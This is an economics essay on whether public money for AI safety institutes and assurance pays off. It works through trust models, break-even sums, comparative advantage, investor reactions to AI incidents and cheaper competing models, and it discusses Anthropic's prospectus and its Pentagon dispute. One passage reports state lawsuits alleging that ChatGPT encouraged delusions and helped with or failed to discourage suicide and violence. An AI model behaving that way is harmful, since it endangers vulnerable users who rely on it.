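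Extra use can also add less to output than existing use. The firms with the most to gain from AI have a strong reason to adopt it early, even without certification. If early adopters gain £50,000 a year each and firms that waited for a certificate gain £10,000, an estimate based on early adopters would overstate the benefit of assurance fivefold. In health care, extra use may instead add more than existing use, because some of the most valuable uses are also among the riskiest and so are held back by doubts about safety.

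### From trust to sales

Frontier Economics tried to quantify the value of trust before it estimated the size of the assurance industry. Its 2023 report for the UK government, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, compares creating a new central AI regulator with changing the rules of existing regulators. Its economists found little evidence on how regulation affects trust, so they based their assumptions on interviews with AI experts and companies. They measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

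| Rule | Assumed rise in trust among the people it affects |
|---|---|
| Companies must be transparent about their AI | 0.50 |
| A ban on the most harmful systems | 0.25 |
| Companies assess their own systems | 0.25 |
| Formal assessment of high-risk systems | 0 |
| A public list of high-risk systems | 0 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 0 |

The most important assumption here is that formal assessment, the rule closest to what assurance firms sell, has zero effect on trust. The economists chose zero because most people wouldn't know that the assessments existed. They could be wrong, especially about hospitals and other professional buyers, but because of this assumption, the model is not evidence that assurance raises trust.

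The economists weighted each effect by the share of the market that the rule would cover, then averaged the results. With a central regulator, the six weighted effects average 0.08 points. With changes to existing rules, the average is 0.13. Averaging is a strange method here, because including a rule that has no effect on trust would lower the estimated total effect. Adding the six effects for a central regulator would give about 0.49 points.

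Frontier Economics then estimated how much more AI people would buy, using a study of how perceived risk affects online shopping. It assumed that regulation would reduce two of the study's five kinds of risk, security risk and social risk. It concluded that intentions to buy AI would rise by 0.38% with a central regulator and by 0.81% with changes to existing rules. If purchases and revenue rose by the same percentages, British AI companies, whose revenue was £23.9 billion in 2024, would take in an extra £91 million or £194 million a year.

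The model also includes a benefit from data sharing, because people who trust AI more share more data with it, which helps companies improve their products. This raises productivity by only 0.012% or 0.026%. The calculation is also hard to follow. Frontier Economics reports that data sharing increases by 1.09% and 2.30%, which implies that trust rises by about 0.16 and 0.34 points, at least twice the averages it gives a page earlier.

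Frontier Economics acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It says the results show only the rough size of the effect, and that its purchase figures may be too high because buying AI differs from shopping online. The purchase figures also rest on what people say they intend to buy, which seems to be the least reliable kind of evidence in this field.

Even so, Frontier Economics expected both kinds of regulation to reduce AI companies' revenue overall, mainly because some products would be banned. Compliance costs would also raise prices, and the model implies that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.7%. At that rate, a price rise of about 1.2% would cancel the larger gain from trust, and about 0.5% would cancel the smaller one. A test that adds £2,000 to the price of a £100,000 system would therefore lose more sales than it gained unless it raised trust by more than Frontier Economics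 assumed. These estimates leave out the value of preventing harm, which is the main reason to regulate.

### Break-even calculations

Another approach is to ask how large the effect would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. In March 2026, RAND applied this method to a $10 billion American programme of research into trustworthy AI. RAND examined whether the programme could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Vérification des faits concernant un investissement majeur national en recherche et développement* (2026), from the discussion website Society Speaks.

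The method works with any benefit that can be given a dollar value. Suppose AI will add 1% to American output of about $30 trillion, or $300 billion a year. A $10 billion programme breaks even if it raises that gain by a thirtieth for one year, or if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, not RAND's, but they show why a large programme can look cheap compared with AI's possible benefits or damage.

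The British calculation is even simpler. It divides AISI's budget for 2025/26 by the GVA of the British AI sector in 2024:

£66 million ÷ £11.8 billion = 0.56%

AISI would therefore pay for itself if it raised the sector's GVA by about 0.6%. The threshold depends on what one counts as a cost and as a gain:

| Assumption | Rise needed to break even |
|---|---|
| AISI costs £66 million, and all the extra GVA is a gain | 0.56% of AI sector GVA |
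| AISI costs £100 million, as it might with the new money | 0.85% of AI sector GVA |
| AISI costs £66 million, but four-fifths of the extra GVA is displacement | 2.8% of AI sector GVA |
| AISI costs £66 million, and gains anywhere in the economy count | 0.002% of British output |

The last threshold is very low, but that doesn't show that AISI meets it, because a break-even threshold is only the cost divided by the size of whatever the programme is supposed to improve. Any other £66 million programme would also need to raise the sector's GVA by only 0.56% to break even, however ineffective it was. Comparing the cost with the whole economy instead of one industry lowers the threshold without making the programme more effective.

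A break-even calculation is more useful when there is an independent estimate of the effect to compare it with. Frontier Economics' estimates of 0.38% and 0.81% fall on either side of the break-even figure of 0.56%, but they are estimates of the effect of new laws, mostly through transparency and bans, rather than of AISI's research and testing.

The calculation can still help a government reject a bad programme. If a £66 million scheme could affect only an industry with a GVA of £100 million, it would have to raise that industry's output by 66% in a year, which is implausible. AISI passes this test, as would almost any small programme connected with AI. Officials cannot tell whether AISI has reached the 0.56% threshold by watching the industry grow, because at its 2024 growth rate the AI sector's GVA rises by that much about every three days.

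## Whether safety capability is a competitive asset

Even if assurance doesn't raise the total use of AI, a country or company known for safe AI might take business from its rivals. A country could also attract testing work, researchers and export sales.

Governments have more reason to pay for a country's reputation for safety than for a company's. A company that wins customers by being safe can pay for its safety work out of the extra sales. But a national reputation helps every firm in the country, including those that contributed nothing, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it.

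### The case for A$100 million a year

The Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, proposes raising the budget of her country's institute from about A$7.5 million a year to as much as A$100 million. Her article for the website Pearls and Irritations calls this a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion. She thinks it could make Australia a world leader in a new industry, for three reasons:

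- More money would let the institute hire leading researchers and test new models early, as AISI does.
- Testing, validation and compliance work tends to cluster around strong institutions, so some of it would come to Australia.
- An early start would let Australia help to write global standards instead of adapting to them later.

Money probably helps an institute get early access to models, but it isn't enough. AISI opened two years before the Australian government announced its own institute, so it has had longer to build relationships with developers. It still lost access for 17 days in 2026 because of a decision in Washington. An Australian institute would depend on the same companies and the same White House.

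Leading can also become more expensive. When Chaney wrote in April 2026, A$100 million was close to AISI's planned budget of about A$115 million a year. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years, AISI will have about A$190 million a year. Australia would also need computing power for its tests. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reports experts' concern that the country invests little in supercomputers and relies on foreign cloud companies. The institute could rent computing power, but some of the A$100 million would then go abroad.

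Chaney gives no example of testing firms clustering around an institute. They might well cluster around a regulator whose approval their customers need. But *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, assigns the institute to monitor and test AI and share information about its risks. The institute's role does not include approving products, so a developer in California would have no obvious reason to move its testing to Sydney.

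Better regulation seems a more likely benefit. Chaney argues that officials without technical expertise may regulate too heavily and lose some of the A$115 billion a year that AI could add to the Australian economy by 2030. A small institute could save more than it costs by preventing one badly designed rule. It could also discover a danger that justifies a stricter rule, which would be a good use of its expertise but would not help the industry grow.

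The Australian advocacy group Good Ancestors had asked the Treasury for less in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). It wanted A$8 million to A$50 million a year for an institute that didn't yet exist. It described the cost as 0.001% to 0.1% of AI's possible yearly benefits, which it put at A$45 billion to A$600 billion by 2030. Those percentages come from dividing the smallest budget by the largest benefit and the largest budget by the smallest benefit. They don't estimate how much of the benefit depends on the institute.

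Good Ancestors also cites a Tech Council of Australia finding that fast adoption of AI would be worth 156% more a year than slow adoption. If slow adoption is worth A$45 billion a year, fast adoption is worth A$115 billion, which matches Chaney's figure. The gain from faster adoption would be A$70 billion, not A$115 billion. If distrust caused a tenth of that gap and the institute removed a hundredth of the distrust, it would add A$70 million a year. That would pay for the institute Good Ancestors wanted but not for Chaney's.

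The submission has a better argument for a specialised industry. Australia has experience with mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. A mining inspector can't necessarily test a language model, but could help decide which failures of a self-driving truck would be dangerous in a mine. Australian firms could plausibly sell that knowledge abroad. To support them, the government would need engineers and test sites for mining equipment, which is a different programme from one for testing the most advanced chatbots.

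### Comparative advantage and leadership

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways call the potential to develop safe AI "perhaps the UK's major comparative advantage" in the global AI market. In economics, a country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at the lowest cost in other goods, which need not be what it does better than anyone else. An invented example shows the difference:

| In a year, 100 specialists can produce | United States | Britain |
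|---|---|---|
| AI models | 10 | 4 |
| Or audits | 500 | 320 |
| Audits gained by giving up one model | 50 | 80 |

The United States is better at both building models and auditing, but Britain has the comparative advantage in audits. If Britain builds one fewer model, it can do 80 more audits. The United States can then do 80 fewer audits and build 1.6 more models, so the two countries together gain 0.6 of a model.

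Britain could have a comparative advantage in assurance without leading the world in it. That advantage wouldn't by itself justify a subsidy, since firms would have a reason to specialise in audits anyway. The case for public money depends on a market failure, such as customers being unable to recognise a good audit.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways support their claim with Britain's large institute, its researchers at Google DeepMind and the Alan Turing Institute, and start-ups such as Mindgard, Advai and Holistic AI. These examples show that Britain has relevant skills, but not that it has a comparative advantage in safety. They also recommend that the government commission a study of Britain's comparative advantages against the EU, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. That study would need to be done before the claim could guide spending.

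Several countries can have successful assurance firms, but only one can have the largest share of the market. If Britain, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Japan each planned to win 15%, their combined target would be 75%, leaving 25% for the United States, China and the EU. Growth in the market would raise everyone's sales, but the shares would still have to add up to 100%.

Countries competing to lead in AI safety can also spend more in total than leadership is worth. Suppose leadership brings one country A$300 million in extra income. If Australia alone spends A$100 million to win it, Australia gains A$200 million. If five countries each spend A$100 million and have equal chances of winning, each can expect A$60 million in income, for an average loss of A$40 million. Their spending may still be worthwhile for its safety benefits, and the countries could avoid much of the contest by specialising,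 with Australia focusing on mining, for example, and Britain on finance.

### How a slower country could overtake

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the RAND Corporation, Jackson (2026) argues that a country might gain from safety even if it never sells an audit, because it would lose less of AI's benefits to accidents.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly linked, a failure spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to power grids, software and supply chains that are already complex and tightly linked. Jackson therefore expects damaging accidents to become a regular result of using AI, even where people try to prevent them.

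He then divides competition in AI into a sprint to develop very advanced systems and a marathon of using them, a distinction he takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Each year after the sprint, the winner receives benefits but also bears the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. The country that accumulates the largest total of benefits minus costs does best in the long run.

Jackson describes four possible futures, in which AI brings a large net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost or a large net cost. Good risk management helps a little in the best future and could decide whether a country survives in the worst. He illustrates the two middle futures with a graph. In both, a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually moves ahead.

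Two hypothetical countries, Leader and Follower, each gain £100 billion a year from AI before subtracting the cost of accidents. Follower starts five years after Leader, but its accidents cost 5% less. If Leader's accidents cost £80 billion a year, its net benefit is £20 billion a year. Follower's accidents then cost £76 billion, so its net benefit is £24 billion. Leader is £100 billion ahead when Follower starts. Follower closes the gap by £4 billion a year and draws level after 25 years, which is 30 years after Leader started.

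The result changes greatly with the cost of accidents:

| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit | Follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £90 billion | £90.5 billion | After 905 years |
| £50 billion | £50 billion | £52.5 billion | After 105 years |
| £80 billion | £20 billion | £24 billion | After 30 years |
| £95 billion | £5 billion | £9.75 billion | After about 10 years |
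| £103 billion | −£3 billion | £2.15 billion | Ahead from the start |

If accidents destroy only a tenth of AI's benefits, a 5% advantage in managing them is almost worthless compared with a five-year head start. The argument works well only if accidents destroy most of those benefits. Jackson himself says that the costs of incidents so far have been relatively modest and have mostly fallen on those who caused them.

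Even the 30-year case depends on several assumptions. Leader could invest its early gains, so a government should value them more than later ones. At a discount rate above about 3.7% a year, Leader's head start is worth more than everything Follower gains afterwards. The example also assumes resilience is free. If it costs Follower £2 billion a year, Follower takes 55 years to catch up, and if it costs £4 billion, Follower never does.

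Leader could also copy Follower's methods. If it did so ten years after starting, it would still be £80 billion ahead and would keep that lead. Trained hospital staff, backup systems and experienced emergency services are much harder to copy than a published test, so they would give Follower a longer advantage.

Jackson's graph shows no accident costs for the runner-up until it gets the technology, although he expects accidents to spread across borders in the worse futures. If Follower, in the last row of the table, lost £5 billion a year to other countries' accidents while it waited, it would start £10 billion behind Leader instead of £15 billion ahead, but would still overtake Leader within two years.

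Other parts of the argument favour Follower. It can learn from Leader's mistakes, and it doesn't have to recover the enormous cost of developing the technology first. Leader also may not be able to keep the technology to itself for long. Jackson's main point is that resilience is a hedge, because nobody knows which future will happen and preparing for accidents helps most in the futures where a country most needs help.

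Jackson's scenarios show what would follow from large benefits, constant costs and a 5% advantage. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is or how much public money would buy the 5%. He also emphasizes how people use AI more than how companies develop it, and he wants companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to prepare, not just national agencies. His argument therefore supports spending on emergency planning and backup systems at least as much as it supports a larger budget for testing new models.

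### Knowledge and companies that leave

Leakage weakens any advantage a country gets from safety research, since its rivals can use the results for free. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that a large country may still fund the research on its own because it has so much to gain. Suppose a £100 million research programme prevents £2 billion of damage worldwide, spread in proportion to the size of economies. The United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, saves about £500 million and would fund the whole programme. Britain, with about 3%, saves £60 million, so it would not fund the programme if it counted only its own gain.

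A country could keep its safety methods secret to protect its advantage, but other countries would then have more accidents, some of which could also harm the first country.

Companies, or at least their profits, can also leave the country. Deloitte's American business bought Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland firm that tested AI models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite the purchase as evidence that British firms can find a niche in assurance. It shows that a large consultancy wanted these skills, but it doesn't show that Britain had an advantage in them.

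In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco firm that tested and protected AI models, so ownership stayed in the United States. In 2025 the Israeli company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, an AI security firm with head offices in Zurich and San Francisco, and planned to build its global centre for AI security around Lakera. In January 2026 Accenture, headquartered in Dublin, agreed to buy Faculty AI, a London firm that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count as part of the ecosystem around AISI. Faculty mostly builds AI for customers rather than providing assurance.

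Selling a firm to a foreign buyer doesn't by itself reduce a country's output. Suppose a British assurance firm has an annual gross value added (GVA) of £10 million, with £8 million in wages and £2 million in profit. A foreign company buys it for £40 million and keeps the staff in Britain. British GVA is still £10 million. The £2 million in profit now goes abroad each year, but the former owners have received £40 million for it. Britain loses output only if the buyer moves the jobs, or if the firm would have grown faster in Britain under its old owners. Neither can be known from an announcement at the time of the sale, so a government would need to track the staff for several years.

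The main reply to the leakage objection is that skills and influence over standards are harder to move than ownership. People who have worked at a local firm may stay in the country, train others and start new companies if they can find customers and investors there. But they may also leave, as Resolution's choice of Berkeley for its main office shows.

Standards can keep work in the country if foreign authorities accept them. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways note that Article 39 of the EU's AI Act could allow British organisations to assess high-risk systems for the European market if Britain reaches an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would be worth more to a testing firm than a reputation for leadership, because the firm could sell assessments that European customers have to buy.

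An early start in writing standards gives a smaller advantage. A British firm that helped write a test may be ready to sell it a year before its competitors, but they can catch up by reading the published standard. Large markets also have more influence over which standards matter. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect European and American rules to strongly influence demand, so a smaller country may gain more from contributing to those rules than from writing its own.

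### What business customers pay for

Demand for safety probably differs between markets. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of people in industry and government for *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), and expects businesses and governments to avoid risk more than consumers do. A bank has to answer for its AI's mistakes, while a person choosing a chatbot may know little about its dangers, and some of the harm may fall on other people.

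Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the usual example of a company that gains from caution. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. This is fairly direct evidence that safety can influence a purchase, though it comes from one of Anthropic's business partners.

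Most of Kahn's other examples concern performance. The design company Figma chose Claude for one product because it wrote better code. Microsoft used it for some office tasks because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models did. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, used it to cut the time for preparing clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to 10 or 15 minutes. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it does their work better.

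An Anthropic executive told Kahn that many customers just want a model that does what they ask and rarely makes things up. Safety research can help with this, so some of Anthropic's safety work may attract customers who have never thought about AI safety. But to these customers, reliability is an ordinary matter of product quality, and a rival can win them over by making its model equally reliable for commercial reasons.

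Market share, even when measured accurately, doesn't show whether customers chose a model for its safety or for other reasons. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI had 25%, but OpenAI disputed the figures. A better test would be to offer buyers pairs of models and vary the price, accuracy and safety record at random. If many buyers accepted a higher price for a better safety record at the same accuracy, safety would have a measurable commercial value.

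Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of whether responsible-AI practices, such as testing for bias and documenting risks, make a company more profitable. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of research on how companies do this work. It finds that staff still lack training, get uneven support from their organisations and have few methods that suit their daily tasks. The uneven support suggests that many managers don't see the work as an obvious source of profit, though they could be wrong.

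A large company could test whether safety work makes it more competitive by introducing safety practices in randomly chosen product teams and comparing their sales, complaints and costs with those of the remaining teams. Comparing companies that do a lot of safety work with those that do little wouldn't settle the question, because rich companies can afford more of it.

### How investors react to failures

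Researchers can estimate what investors think an accident costs a company from the change in its share price. If the shares fall 4% on a day when their usual relationship with the market predicts a fall of 1%, the "abnormal return" is −3%, which is a loss of £300 million for a company worth £10 billion. Averaging over many incidents should remove most of the effect of unrelated news about each company.

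*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents. But the study covers only five American firms, so one large loss could dominate the average. If four firms lost 5% and the fifth lost 85%, the average would be −21%. For the financial industry as a whole, the study found a fall of only 0.13% over three days.

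Research on cyber attacks shows how much such results depend on the method. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found abnormal returns similar to those in earlier research. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by the same researchers, then corrects for two problems. Share prices are more volatile around an incident, so large movements happen more often by chance. Companies' share prices also tend to move together, so 100 incidents provide less evidence than 100 independent observations would. After these corrections, the paper finds no statistically significant effect across the market.

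Individual companies may still have lost a lot. But if investors often ignore cyber attacks, which can stop a company from working, they may also ignore a biased hiring tool, or never hear about it. The consultancy Oxford Economics says that companies describe AI risks so generally that their filings reveal little about the number or severity of their incidents. Investors can't reward safer companies without knowing which ones they are. A government could help by requiring companies to report incidents, which would probably cost taxpayers less than subsidising safety work in each company.

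Investors might even punish caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could see Anthropic as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, says the company must balance investors' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. This implies that safety does not always increase profits.

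### Anthropic's sales and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has emphasised safety and still grown extremely fast. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. He links the slowdown mainly to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's reputation for safety presumably changed little in those three months, so his account suggests that capability affects sales from one quarter to the next more than that reputation does.

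Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will take other steps to control the pace of AI development only if the whole industry joins in. If he is right, Anthropic expects some safety measures to put a company at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. Public rules that bind every developer would remove that disadvantage, but grants to one company would not.

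Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows another way caution can lose sales. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to hear the case.

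The prospectus warns that the dispute could make customers delay purchases, buy elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported similar warnings earlier in October. Companies list possible problems in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that customers have left. Revenue kept growing after February, but the dispute might have slowed that growth, or the refusal might have attracted some customers.

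CNAS expects governments to be careful customers who value safety, yet this government excluded a supplier over the safeguards the supplier insisted on. The exclusion can be consistent with that expectation, because a defence ministry may want a model that obeys instructions reliably and also object to a company deciding which instructions are acceptable. Testing would help a company sell a reliable model but would not resolve that objection.

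Any advantage Anthropic has could also disappear quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has committed to paying for enormous amounts of computing. A reputation for safety is worth less if customers can switch to a more capable model as soon as a competitor releases one.

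### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make safety profitable by making failures expensive. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight American state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. The courts have not yet ruled on the states' claims.

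A company can treat such a case as an expected cost. Safety work costing $200 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion settlement from 10% to 5%, saving $250 million on average, but not if it lowers the chance only to 7%, saving $150 million. These figures are invented, but AI companies have already paid large settlements for other reasons. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose pirated books it had used, according to an article by Kahn that year.

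Avoiding lawsuits saves a safer company money, even if it doesn't increase sales and customers may not notice. This gives the company an advantage over competitors that have to cover legal costs through higher prices or lower profits. But court cases take years, so a company that is losing money and racing to release its next model may care more about this quarter's customers than about a settlement it might eventually have to pay.

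### Competition from cheaper models

In late 2025 Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks, but he expected this to change as the differences between models narrowed. Competitors' models were already much cheaper than Claude, and Chinese companies were giving away powerful coding models. An IBM executive told him that a product built partly on Claude would have been too expensive if IBM had used only Claude. CNAS is uncertain how much of the market will go to cheap AI that is "good enough".

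Customers will pay only so much more for a safer model. A bank, for example, might have to choose between two models that do the same work, one costing £100,000 a year with a 2% chance of a serious failure and the other costing £10,000 a year with a 3% chance.

| Cost of a failure to the bank | Safer model, price plus expected loss | Cheaper model, price plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £200,000 | £160,000 |
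| £20 million | £500,000 | £610,000 |

The bank should choose the safer model only if a failure would cost the bank more than £9 million. If half the harm falls on customers who can't recover their losses, the total harm has to exceed £18 million before the bank has a financial reason to choose the safer model.
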